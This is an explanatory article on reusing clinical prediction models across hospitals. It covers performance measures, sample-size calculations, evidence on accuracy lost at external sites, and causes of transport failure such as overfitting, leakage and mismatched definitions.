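# Reusing clinical AI models across hospitals: why transfer fails and how to design, share and adapt portable models

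## What a clinical prediction model is and what changes when it moves

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has a particular disease now or will have a particular event within a set time. Models range from short equations that a doctor could work out on a calculator to neural networks that take in a scan or thousands of entries from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file in which a hospital keeps a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs and notes. Hospitals use the probabilities to decide, for instance, whom to watch more closely or send for surgery. Building a good model takes many records and a lot of expert labour, so hospitals have good reason to use each other's. But a model often performs worse at the second hospital than at the first, even when it is unchanged.

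### One risk score at work

Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, runs a model called the Advance Alert Monitor in its 21 hospitals in Northern California. It estimates the chance that an adult on an ordinary ward will die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the model as a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the inputs converted into a probability. The inputs include laboratory results, vital signs, neurological status, long-standing illnesses and the time the patient has spent in hospital. The team set the weights using 649,418 hospital stays from 2010 to 2013. The patient deteriorated in 19,153 of them.

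The software recalculates the risk every hour and raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%, the alert threshold. At this threshold, the model produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of deteriorations. The alert goes to a specially trained nurse working remotely, who reads the chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse on the ward. The rapid-response nurse then assesses the patient and calls the physician. In Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time in-hospital alerts associated with lower patient mortality*, Escobar explains that alerts go to the remote nurse first to spare ward staff unnecessary interruptions.

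Kaiser switched the program on in stages at 19 hospitals. Where it was running, patients who reached its threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals still waiting for it, after adjustment for age, illness and other differences. Logistics mostly determined the order of the rollout, with little randomisation, so something other than the program may explain part of the difference. Any benefit also came from the nurses and response teams as much as from the equation, so a hospital that copied only the equation would have no reason to expect the same result.

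The stays from 2010 to 2013 are the model's training data. Each has a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, which here is an unplanned transfer or a death on the ward. The records that the software processes in daily use are the application data. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, use "site" for a location in time as well as space, so the same hospital five years later is a different site. By that definition, Kaiser's model moved to a new site even within the company, because its training data end in 2013 and the rollout began in 2016.

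Two models with the same purpose can have different labels. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) presents another deterioration score for ward patients, built on records from seven Illinois hospitals. Its label also combines death on the ward with transfer to intensive care, but it looks 24 hours ahead instead of 12, and it includes expected transfers because the team could not tell them apart from unexpected ones. Accuracy figures for the two scores are therefore not directly comparable. A stricter label can also lower a model's measured accuracy at a new hospital, and Lasko and colleagues give this as part of the reason for the drop in accuracy of the sepsis model from the EHR vendor Epic.

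### Measures of performance

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the common measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper applies ADNEX to 894 women from outside its training data, 434 of whom had cancer. The model gave 578 women a probability above the 10% threshold, and 414 of those had cancer.

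Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag (296 of 460, or 64%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (414 of 578, or 72%). A doctor looking at an alert needs the PPV, because sensitivity and specificity are calculated for patients grouped by their true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the model runs.

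All of these change with the threshold. Lowering it catches more cancers but also flags more women without cancer. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be chosen for medical reasons. They explain that a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every cancer correctly treated with one.

Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also called the C statistic. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91 and Kaiser's model 0.82. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at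 0.91, even though every woman would then fall far below the threshold for surgery.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the event. To check it, analysts fit a small regression on the new patients,

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk),

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1. Zero is ideal, a positive value means that the predicted risks are too low on average, and a negative value means that they are too high. The calibration slope is the value of b when the regression is free to choose both. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and a at zero, patients with a predicted risk of 90% would really have a risk of 75%, and those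 at 10% would really be at 25%.

ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, close to the ideal of 1, but an intercept of 0.81, well above the ideal of 0. With that intercept, the true odds were about 2.25 times the predicted odds, so a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had a true risk nearer 20%. The model ranked these women very well but understated their risk by about half at the point where the surgeon has to choose. Because a model can overestimate risk in one range and underestimate it in another, Van Calster and colleagues also ask for a calibration plot, which compares predicted and observed risk across the whole scale.

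Net benefit, unlike these figures, measures whether using the model is better than not using it. It is the proportion of patients who are true positives minus the proportion who are false positives, with the false positives weighted by the odds of the threshold (1 to 9 for a threshold of 10%). The net benefit of ADNEX is 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or 0.44, compared with 0.43 for extensive surgery on every woman. The model added little at this threshold, despite its AUROC of 0.91, because half the women had cancer and operating extensively on everyone was already nearly as good, so a model can't be judged useful just because its AUROC exceeds some cutoff.

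### The same model where the disease is rarer

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. At hospital A 10% of patients have the disease, and at hospital B 2% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| PPV | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

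In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Nearly half of the alerts at hospital A are for sick patients, compared with about one in seven at hospital B. Both hospitals use the same model, and its AUROC is the same at both because AUROC compares one sick patient with one healthy patient, regardless of how many of each there are. A PPV in a brochure therefore applies only to hospitals with roughly the same prevalence as the one where it was measured.

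Calibration suffers too. Suppose the model was perfectly calibrated at A. The odds of disease at B are lower by a factor of 5.4, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of about 4%, and the calibration intercept at B is about −1.7. This error is easy to correct once someone notices it, at least in simple models.

Low PPVs are common in ward monitoring because few patients deteriorate on any given day. In a retrospective test on 1.77 million admissions, Churpek and colleagues found that eCARTv5 had a PPV of 9.0% and a sensitivity of 51.8% at its moderate-risk threshold, and a PPV of 14.2% and a sensitivity of 38.6% at its high-risk threshold. They counted every recalculated score separately, so these percentages describe scores rather than patients. The older scores they tested alongside it had PPVs between 5.4% and 12.2%.

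The arithmetic for hospitals A and B holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the model moves. They often change, because hospitals differ in which patients they admit and in how and when staff record data. With the same weights, the eCARTv5 model had an AUROC of 0.872 in one health system and 0.807 in another.

### Internal, external and local validation

Validation means testing a finished model, and the word covers several different tests. Internal validation uses patients from the population that supplied the training data. It is necessary because a model fits chance patterns in its training data as well as real ones (overfitting), so it performs better on those data than on new patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) shows the size of the effect with data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. A model that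 predicted death from 14 variables had an AUROC of 0.815 when it was fitted to all the patients. When it was refitted on small samples and scored on those same samples, its AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. Resampling methods remove most of this optimism. In cross-validation, for example, the analyst repeatedly refits the model with one portion of the data left out and tests it on that portion.

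External validation tests a model on data from a setting that played no part in its development, such as another hospital, another country, or the same hospital in a later period. The strength of the evidence depends on the setting. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (Wynants, Kent and colleagues, 2019) considers a model built at several specialist centres in one country. If the model performs well on each centre when trained on the others, that is strong evidence that it will work at the country's other specialist centres, but it remains unclear whether it will work at general hospitals or at specialist centres abroad.

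Local validation tests a model on data from the hospital that intends to use it. The trial of eCARTv5 in 21 hospitals was a local validation for those hospitals and an external one for all others. In the prospective part of the trial, which used new admissions, the calibration intercept was 0.36 and the slope 1.07, and the model underestimated risk among the highest-scoring patients. Another hospital cannot tell from these results whether the model's error there would be larger or in the opposite direction. Collins and colleagues accordingly object to calling any model "validated", as if no further testing were needed, and want a separate test for each population in which it will be used. Good results at many sites do make success at the next one more likely, but Collins and colleagues also suspect that journals mostly receive favourable results, which is a reason to discount a favourable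 published record.

### A problem as old as the field

In *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (1961), the physician Homer Warner and colleagues described a computer program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. It took the frequency of each of 33 diagnoses (one of them "normal") among patients referred to their laboratory, multiplied in the frequency of each symptom in each disease, and rescaled the results into probabilities. They expected disease frequencies and patients' ages to vary between populations, but thought that the symptom frequencies "should remain constant from one laboratory to the next". The example of hospitals A and B rests on the same assumption. As Lasko and colleagues recount, the program failed on outside data. Bruce and Yarnall followed up in 1966 with data from three sites, saw similar failures, and attributed them to differences in symptom frequencies.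 In 1973 the clinical epidemiologist Alvan Feinstein argued that probabilistic diagnosis was unsound in principle because the accuracy of observations, the prevalence of disease and even the definitions of findings varied from place to place. In 1981 the surgeon Tim de Dombal, who had large surveys of how disease presents in different regions, doubted that anyone could build a diagnostic program on one site's data that would work at others.

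### What hospitals can share, and who takes part

De Dombal also found that probabilities pooled from all the sites worked much better at each contributing site than probabilities borrowed from a single other site, though not quite as well as the site's own. Much of the later work on reuse tries to benefit from other hospitals' data without losing the local fit. What hospitals share can take three forms.

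A finished model arrives with its weights fixed. The receiving hospital connects its data and runs the model, perhaps with a small correction to the predicted probabilities. A pretrained base, or foundation model, is a large model trained on many records without labels for any particular task. The receiving hospital trains it further on its own records for the prediction it wants. A training recipe specifies which patients to include, how to define the label, which inputs to use and how to fit the model. It contains no weights, so each hospital trains its own model.

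The recipe requires the most local data. At Kaiser's rate of deterioration, about 3% of stays, a hospital with 5,000 ward admissions a year would need roughly 130 years to collect as many cases as Kaiser's model was trained on. A usable model may need far fewer cases, but a small hospital will run short of rare outcomes well before a large one.

Reusing a model involves a developer who builds it, the receiving hospital, often a vendor who sells it and connects it to the EHR, and sometimes a regulator. eCARTv5 involved all four. Researchers at the universities of Wisconsin and Chicago developed it with other hospitals and with AgileMD, a San Francisco company, and the US Food and Drug Administration cleared AgileMD's product based on the same study. The developers and the vendor therefore overlap, and they also ran the largest test of the model. The receiving hospital has to choose the threshold,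 find staff to answer the alerts and check the scores against its own patients' outcomes.

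## Choosing between an existing model and a new one

A hospital that wants to predict an outcome can adopt an existing model or build its own. Researchers have mostly built new models. Critics consider this wasteful because it has produced a vast number of models that were made for one site or study and never used elsewhere. Defenders of local models answer that a model that helps patients at one hospital is worth having even if it works nowhere else. Both sides are partly right, and the choice often depends on how many patients the hospital has and whether any existing model fits the decision it has to make.

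### A quarter of a million papers

Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* that 248,431 papers published from 1950 to 2024 developed a new model. Their search of PubMed and Embase for 1995 to 2020 returned 5.7 million records. They drew 410 at random from each year, 10,660 in all, and screened them by hand. The sample contained 109 papers that developed a model by regression and 113 that used other methods, such as machine learning. Scaling up the yearly shares gave about 148,000 development papers for 1995 to 2020, and the team extended that trend to estimate the total for 1950 to 2024.

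About 100,000 of those papers fall in years that nobody sampled, which makes the total less certain. Arshi and colleagues also counted papers that update an existing model as development papers, so the total includes some reuse. But they searched only for English-language articles, using search terms that predate the boom in machine learning, and they think the true number is probably higher. For the sampled years, they estimated that about 36,000 papers test a model externally, or one for every four that develop one.

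Many models exist, but other hospitals often cannot run them from the paper alone. Only 37 of the 109 regression papers gave the full formula, including the intercept, which is needed to calculate a probability. Only 31 reported anything about calibration.

The same group followed the 109 papers forward in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025), searching everything that had cited them up to early 2022. They found a later external validation for 18 (17%) and estimated the chance of one within ten years at 16%. Only one paper's model had an impact study, which examines whether using a model changes decisions, costs or patients' health. Papers that presented the model in a usable form, such as a formula, chart or points score, were externally validated at about four times the rate of the others (hazard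 ratio 4.25, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.2). The team added this comparison after the fact, and it rests on 18 validated models. The difference may partly reflect motivation, since authors who want others to use their model may well both publish it in usable form and arrange the validation. Still, a model is much harder for outsiders to test if the paper omits it.

Arshi and colleagues also asked the developers whether anyone used their models. They received replies about 34 papers, and for 17 of these the developers said that clinicians used the model, at a median of five sites. Only four of those 17 models had an external validation after publication, and none had an impact study. Developers whose models were in use may have been more likely to reply, and some may have overstated the uptake. But even if every model without a reply went unused, 16% of the sample reached patients. This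 is a separate concern from waste, because clinicians were relying on these models and most had no published test outside the original paper.

### Why most models stay on paper

In *All models are wrong and yours are useless*, Markowetz (2024), a cancer researcher in Cambridge, describes helping to define subtypes of colon cancer. Other scientists often cite the work, but as far as Markowetz can tell, no clinic regularly applies it to patients. One reason is that academic careers reward novelty, so a researcher gains more from publishing another model than from working out how to install an established one in a hospital's software. Reviewers of models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, found 408 models but few external validations.

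The other reasons concern the models themselves. Many need data that ordinary hospitals do not collect, such as several kinds of molecular measurement on the same tumour. Others sort patients by prognosis without pointing to any treatment, so the result does not change what a doctor does.

Markowetz's counter-example is Predict Breast, which estimates how different treatments would change a woman's chance of survival after surgery for early breast cancer. It uses information that almost every doctor already has, such as age and tumour size, and directly informs the choice of treatment. By early 2024 doctors had used it 2.5 million times. Major funders had turned down applications to support it because they thought it was unlikely to be widely used, and a charitable donation paid for its European regulatory approval.

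A hospital comparing existing models can use this diagnosis to rule some out, because a model that requires a test the hospital does not run is useless there, however accurate it was elsewhere.

### The case for local models

In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) object to the demand that a model be shown to work at many hospitals before it is considered useful. They imagine a large specialist hospital, A, that builds a model to identify patients at high risk of a contagious diarrhoeal infection. A prospective study shows that the model helps staff to prevent outbreaks. A rural partner, hospital B, adopts the model but gets poor results, because the model had adapted unnoticed to hospital A's programme to control antibiotic use, and hospital B has no such programme. Futoma and colleagues argue that hospital A should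 clearly keep using the model.

They argue more broadly that local practice carries predictive information. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, for example, so a model that predicts death is largely predicting whose treatment will end. Those decisions depend on the patient's wishes and the unit's habits. A model stripped of everything specific to one hospital loses this signal, and they say it often has mediocre or poor performance at many sites instead of strong performance at one. They also point out that the demand for generality benefits journals with a wide readership, which prefer findings that apply widely, and vendors, which can spread the cost of one model over many customers.

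Futoma and colleagues require a local model to keep working on later patients at its own hospital, and staff to watch for declining performance as patients and practice change. They accept that a model meant to reveal the biology of a disease should not depend on one hospital's habits, and that hospital A's model might work at a neighbouring specialist hospital with very similar practices. Data from several centres may produce more general models and are the only way to check that a model transfers. They also suggest that hospital A can share its training method even with hospitals where its model fails.

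### What each side has to concede

As the example of hospitals A and B shows, a model's failure at B is no evidence against using it at A. This is a much weaker defence of the papers that Arshi and colleagues sampled. Futoma and colleagues require a test on later patients at the home hospital, and Arshi and colleagues counted tests in a different time period as external validation. Even so, only 25 of the 109 papers (23%) had any external validation, either in the original publication or afterwards. Of the 17 models in clinical use, at least 11 had none. Hospitals may have run checks that they never published, but outsiders cannot tell.

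A local model can also stop fitting the hospital it was built for. If hospital A ended its antibiotic programme, it would resemble hospital B, and A's model could then fail at A for the same reason as at B. Each hospital with its own model has to detect such changes and refit the model itself. A small rural hospital like B may have too few infections on record to use A's recipe.

Defenders of local models can fairly reply that the count of papers does not show how many hospitals would do better by borrowing a model. Two models of the same outcome may suit different hospitals because they use different inputs, and a model without external validation may work well where it was developed. The advice to stop building also requires a suitable existing model, and some fields have none. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity*, a 2026 review of models that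 predict heart damage from a class of cancer immunotherapy drugs, found quality problems and a high risk of bias in every model. Most of the newly developed models were based on too few cases, and only seven models had any external validation, so a hospital treating these patients would find little worth borrowing.

### How much data each route needs

The number of patients needed for a new model depends on how many weights the developer estimates and how well the inputs predict the outcome. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, set out four calculations for yes-or-no outcomes and take the largest answer. The calculation that often gives the largest answer is the one that limits overfitting:

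n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)).

Here n is the number of patients and p is the number of candidate weights, including those the developer tries and then drops. S is the calibration slope expected on new patients from the same population. A target of 0.9 means the developer should need to shrink the weights by only about 10% to stop the predictions from being too extreme. R² is the Cox–Snell value, which measures how much of the variation in the outcome the model explains.

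The formula comes from an older estimate, S = 1 − p/LR, where LR is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits its training data than a model with no inputs. A useless input still raises LR by about one on average, by chance, so roughly p units of LR are due to chance, and S is the share of the improvement that is real. LR equals −n ln(1 − R²/S), where R²/S is the inflated value of R² in the training data. Substituting this into the estimate and solving for n gives the formula.

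With p = 20, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.05, R²/S is 0.0556 and ln(1 − R²/S) is −0.0572. Multiplying this by S − 1, which is −0.1, gives 0.00572. Dividing 20 by 0.00572 gives about 3,500 patients.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the Cox–Snell R² cannot reach 1, so a value of 0.05 is less weak than it sounds. The maximum is 0.75 when half the patients have the outcome and 0.33 when 5% do. Since nobody knows R² before building the model, one convention is to assume 15% of the maximum, which is 0.05 when 5% of patients have the outcome. The simulation study *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* (2021) used this convention, and in those scenarios the overfitting calculation always determined the required sample size. The table applies the convention to a model with 20 weights.

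| Patients with the outcome | Ceiling of R² | R² assumed | Patients needed | Of whom with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.095 | about 1,800 | 360 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.05 | about 3,500 | 175 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.016 | about 11,000 | 110 |

Developers have long used a simpler rule of ten patients with the outcome for every weight. For 20 weights, the rule gives 200 cases in every setting, which is too few in the top row and more than the formula requires in the other two.

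The median regression paper in Arshi and colleagues' sample had 305 patients, enough to support only three weights even with an R² of 0.1. A hospital with 5,000 ward admissions a year and Kaiser's 3% rate of deterioration would reach the minimum for 20 weights in about a year, so it could build a modest local model of a fairly common event. An intensive care unit with 500 admissions a year would need more than 20 years to reach that minimum for an outcome that affects 1% of admissions.

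These figures are minimums, and they hold only on average. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) stresses that current methods target expected performance, so a particular dataset of the recommended size can still produce a poor model. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2025) lets developers set a stricter goal, such as a 90% chance that the calibration slope will fall between 0.9 and 1.1. The developer supplies a plausible reference model and a realistic set of patients. The software then simulates thousands of development studies of a given size and records how far each resulting model falls short of the reference. Unlike the earlier formulas, this method also works for random forests and other machine learning.

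Recalibrating an existing model means estimating two parameters, the intercept and slope of the calibration regression, instead of 20 weights and an intercept. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, needed little more than a new intercept. Recalibration takes much less data, but the saving is smaller than the parameter counts suggest because the hospital must also test whether the model works on its patients. An old rule of thumb for such a test is at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, which means 2,000 patients at an outcome rate of 5%. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) recommend calculating the sample size for the specific model and setting instead, and they warn that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers. A new model also needs a test on later patients, in addition to the data used to build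 it. A hospital with too few patients for any of this is safest using a model that has performed well at many similar hospitals.

Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, compared local and borrowed data for predicting death in intensive care at a university hospital in Dresden, using 28 routine measurements. They trained some models on between 250 and 16,000 Dresden patients, and others on the same patients plus 55,832 from a hospital in Boston. Adding the Boston data helped when there were few Dresden patients. Models trained on Dresden data alone became better at about 500 patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input, and 4,250 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Models trained only on Boston data had an AUROC 0.06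 to 0.10 lower in Dresden than in Boston, with the smallest drop for logistic regression.

This is good evidence for Futoma and colleagues, and the crossover for logistic regression is surprisingly early. But the comparison used only AUROC. About 6% of the Dresden patients died, so 500 patients include fewer than 30 deaths. A regression with 28 inputs fitted to so few deaths would probably give probabilities that are far too extreme, and AUROC does not measure this. At that sample size, Boston patients also outnumbered Dresden patients by more than 100 to one, so the pooled model was mostly a Boston model. The study did not test a model trained in Boston and then adjusted to Dresden, which is how a hospital would normally reuse one. It does show that a simple local model is competitive from a few hundred or a few thousand patients upward, so a hospital with that much data should include one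 in its comparison.

### From search to decision

Before looking for models, the hospital should write down the decision that the prediction will inform, who will make it and what they could do differently. Markowetz's checklist for developers includes the question of whether there is a clear decision point three times. These details determine the relevant patients and outcome, when the prediction is needed and which inputs are available then, which rules out many candidate models.

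Systematic reviews are the quickest place to look for an existing model. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a review from 2025, found that over 90% of models in its field had no external validation, but it identified five that had predicted well in external tests and recommended trying them in local settings. However, only 35 of the 109 papers that Arshi and colleagues followed had appeared in a review, so the hospital should also search the databases and ask its EHR vendor which models it supplies.

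The hospital then checks that it can obtain each candidate model in full. For a regression, that means every weight, the intercept, and the definition and unit of each input; for a machine learning model, it means the trained model and the code that prepares its inputs. If a paper leaves these out, the hospital can write to its authors, though Arshi and colleagues heard back about only 34 of their 109 papers.

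*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a standard tool for appraising the candidates that remain. It has 16 questions about how the developers built the model and 18 about how they or others tested it. The questions cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. An appraiser answers each question on a scale from yes to no and rates each domain low, high or unclear. According to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a 2026 review that applied the tool, one high domain makes the whole rating high, and a low rating requires every applicable domain to be low. Appraisers also judge whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use.

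A high risk of bias means that the published performance figures may be wrong, usually in the model's favour, but the model itself may still be sound. Rejecting every model rated at high risk would often leave a hospital with none, so it should look at the reason for the rating. If the developers used an input that staff record only after the event being predicted, the model cannot work in practice, and local testing will not change that. If they tested the model on too few patients, a proper local test will supply the missing evidence.

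The hospital next tests the remaining models on the same set of its own recent patients, because published AUROCs are not directly comparable. The comparison should include current practice, whether that is an older score or unaided judgement. If there are enough data, it should also include a simple regression trained locally and tested on patients from a later period than its training data. The hospital should recalibrate each borrowed model before judging it. Net benefit at the threshold where staff would act then shows whether any of the models improves on current practice.

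A new model is justified if no existing model addresses the decision, if the available ones need inputs that the hospital does not record, or if the best of them still ranks patients poorly. Recalibration cannot fix poor ranking because it leaves patients in the same order. A new model is also reasonable when a regression model fitted to local data clearly outperforms the recalibrated existing models on later patients and the hospital has staff to maintain it. Enough data is necessary but does not justify a new model by itself. *Development and internal validation of a 5-year major cardiovascular and cerebrovascular events* (2026) used the formula above to plan for 2,394 patients and 12 weights, in a field that already had more than 300 risk models.

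If the candidate models fail and the hospital has too few patients to train a new one, it can re-estimate some of an existing model's weights, adapt a foundation model that serves many prediction tasks, or pool its records with those of similar hospitals. It can also go without a model, which is better than relying on one that was fitted to 305 patients and that nobody has tested since.

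## Finding out why a model fails at a new hospital

When a borrowed model performs worse on local patients than in its published tests, the cause may be a fault in the model, an error in its inputs, or patients who are harder to tell apart. A laboratory result in the wrong unit and a difference in how two hospitals treat the disease can lower the AUROC by the same amount, but a programmer can correct the unit in an afternoon, whereas the treatment difference may require new model weights.

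### How much accuracy models lose

The best estimate of how much performance machine learning models lose at a new hospital comes from intensive care. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration from routine records. Only 84 of them tested a model at a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. The AUROC there was on average 0.037 lower than in the internal test (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). It fell by more than 0.05 in about half the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. An earlier version with 39 validated studies, *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2023), found the same average drop, though only 38.6% of models lost more than 0.05. The average seems fairly stable,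 but results vary so widely that it is a poor guide to any one model.

The true loss may be larger, because researchers who test a model elsewhere may have built it to transfer, and untested models could do worse. AUROC can also hide a failure. In a 2019 public competition to predict sepsis, AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the models scored worse than making no predictions at all on a measure that rewarded timely warnings. Seventy of the 84 studies used one or both of two public American datasets, so the estimate mostly describes transfers to or from a few familiar sources.

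Reviews from 2025 and 2026 in other fields found fewer external tests and some steeper drops in performance. *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* found external validation in 6 of 23 studies. One model's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.80 in its developers' own external test, then to 0.63 when another team tested it in several countries. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* covered 110 models, only one of which had an independent external test. That model scored 0.590 and 0.523 in two outside groups, not much better than chance. In *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis*, all four externally validated studies reported a decline. The smallest decline was 2.3%. In the largest, balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) fell from 78.9% to 59.3%.

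Two reviews found little or no gap between internal and external performance. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.839 for internal tests and 0.830 for external ones, and *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* reports 0.83 and 0.87. But the internal and external averages cover different sets of studies. Only 6 of the 30 colitis studies ran both kinds of test, so the comparison can't show what happens to a single model when it moves to a new hospital.

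Cardiology has the largest collection of tests. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, by the Tufts team that runs a registry of 1,382 cardiovascular models, found 2,030 published external validations. The team measured how much of a model's advantage over chance (its AUROC minus 0.5) was lost on new patients. The median loss was 11.1%, equivalent to a fall in AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.77. It was 3.7% when the new patients closely resembled the original ones and 17.2% when they resembled them only distantly.

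The same group then tested 104 of the registry's models on patients from clinical trials, in 158 combinations of model and trial data (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022, *Generalizability of cardiovascular disease clinical prediction models*). The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, so the models lost about half of their advantage over chance. This was partly because the trial patients were less varied than the patients used to develop the models.

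### When the new patients are harder to rank

A narrower range of patient risk lowers the AUROC even if every predicted risk is correct. Suppose half the patients at one hospital have a risk of 10% and the other half a risk of 50%. A model that gives each patient exactly the right risk has an AUROC of 0.74. At another hospital, half the patients have a risk of 25% and half a risk of 35%. The average risk is 30% at both hospitals and the model is still exactly right, but its AUROC at the second is 0.56 because the patients' risks are so similar.

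Gulati and colleagues used the model-based C statistic to separate the effect of a change in patients from errors in the model. This statistic is the AUROC that the model would have among the new patients if all its predicted risks were correct. An analyst can approximate it by simulating an outcome for each patient from the model's predicted risk, then measuring the AUROC on the simulated outcomes. The gap between the original AUROC and the model-based one reflects the change in patients, and the gap between the model-based AUROC and the one observed at the new hospital reflects errors in the model.

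In the cardiovascular tests, each gap accounted for about half the loss. Where the trial patients closely resembled the original ones, the change in patients accounted for about two-thirds of the loss. Adjusting the model's weights cannot recover the part caused by the change in patients. The model may still be of little use at the new hospital, because a score that falls between 25% and 35% for nearly everyone will seldom change a decision.

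### Causes that developers can control

Lasko and colleagues attribute every failure to transfer to differences between the training data and the application data in how the variables are distributed and related. They call the sources of these differences experimental if they arise from how the developers built and applied the model, and inherent if they arise from how hospitals generate clinical data. More care can reduce the experimental sources.

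Overfitting is an experimental source of transport failure, and it also lowers accuracy on new patients at the model's own hospital. Lasko and colleagues think that unrecognised overfitting causes a noticeable share of reported transport failures.

Information leaks also make a model look better than it is. A leak occurs when the training data contain information that will not be available when the model runs. Suppose the training records of sepsis patients run from admission to the onset of sepsis, while everyone else's run to discharge. Time since admission then partly reveals the label, as does any event that typically happens near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator. Data from just before the label can leak more subtly. If doctors have already started antibiotics, a model that predicts sepsis from the antibiotics is relying on the doctors' suspicion. Information can also leak between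 the training and test sets. CheXNet, a well-known model for chest X-rays, at first used data split by image instead of by patient, so images of the same person could appear in both sets.

Overfitting and leaks inflate the original figure, so part of the apparent loss at the new hospital is accuracy that the model never had.

Mismatched definitions are another experimental source of failure. The new hospital may define the outcome differently, as happened with Epic's sepsis model, or may record an input under another code or in another unit. The model then receives a different variable under the same name, and an analyst can easily mistake the effect of this mismatch for a difference between patients.

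The last experimental source in the taxonomy is using a model to answer a question it was not trained to answer. The standard example is a pneumonia model.

### The pneumonia model and patients with asthma

In 1997 researchers published a model, trained on hospital patients with pneumonia, that estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual inpatient care. They wanted to know which patients could safely go home, which depends on how likely a patient is to survive without inpatient care. They had no data on that, so they explicitly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for patients at low risk of dying in hospital.

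In the training data, pneumonia patients with asthma survived more often than those without asthma because they were more likely to go straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a low risk for them under usual care. A doctor who sent them home because of that prediction would remove the treatment that had kept their risk low.

In 2015 another team noticed the problem while testing a method for building models whose terms a person can inspect. They changed the weight for asthma and other weights that seemed counterintuitive by hand. Later authors cited only the 2015 work and presented the case as an example of machine learning missing vital context.

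Lasko and colleagues argue that both responses misread the problem, because the model predicted what it was trained to predict, while its users wanted to know how patients would do if treated at home. Editing weights is therefore a weak remedy, since any other condition that gets patients extra care will distort the prediction in the same way, and an editor will correct only the weights that look odd. Reliable predictions about home treatment need data on comparable patients who went home, or a causal analysis designed for that question.

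The asthma weight could also fail at a second hospital that asked the original question. If staff there did not send asthma patients straight to intensive care, those patients would probably die more often than the model predicts.

### Causes in the way hospitals work

The simplest inherent source is a difference in how common the causes of a disease are. Lasko and colleagues use heart attack as their example. A heart attack is the sudden death of heart muscle, usually caused by a blocked artery, and that mechanism should work the same way everywhere. But the upstream causes, such as genes, diet, exercise and medication, vary from place to place and over time, so the frequency of heart attacks varies too. The mix of subtypes can also vary. If some forms of a disease are easier to predict than others, the same model will do better at a hospital that sees more of the easy ones, which is one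 way accuracy can rise at a new site.

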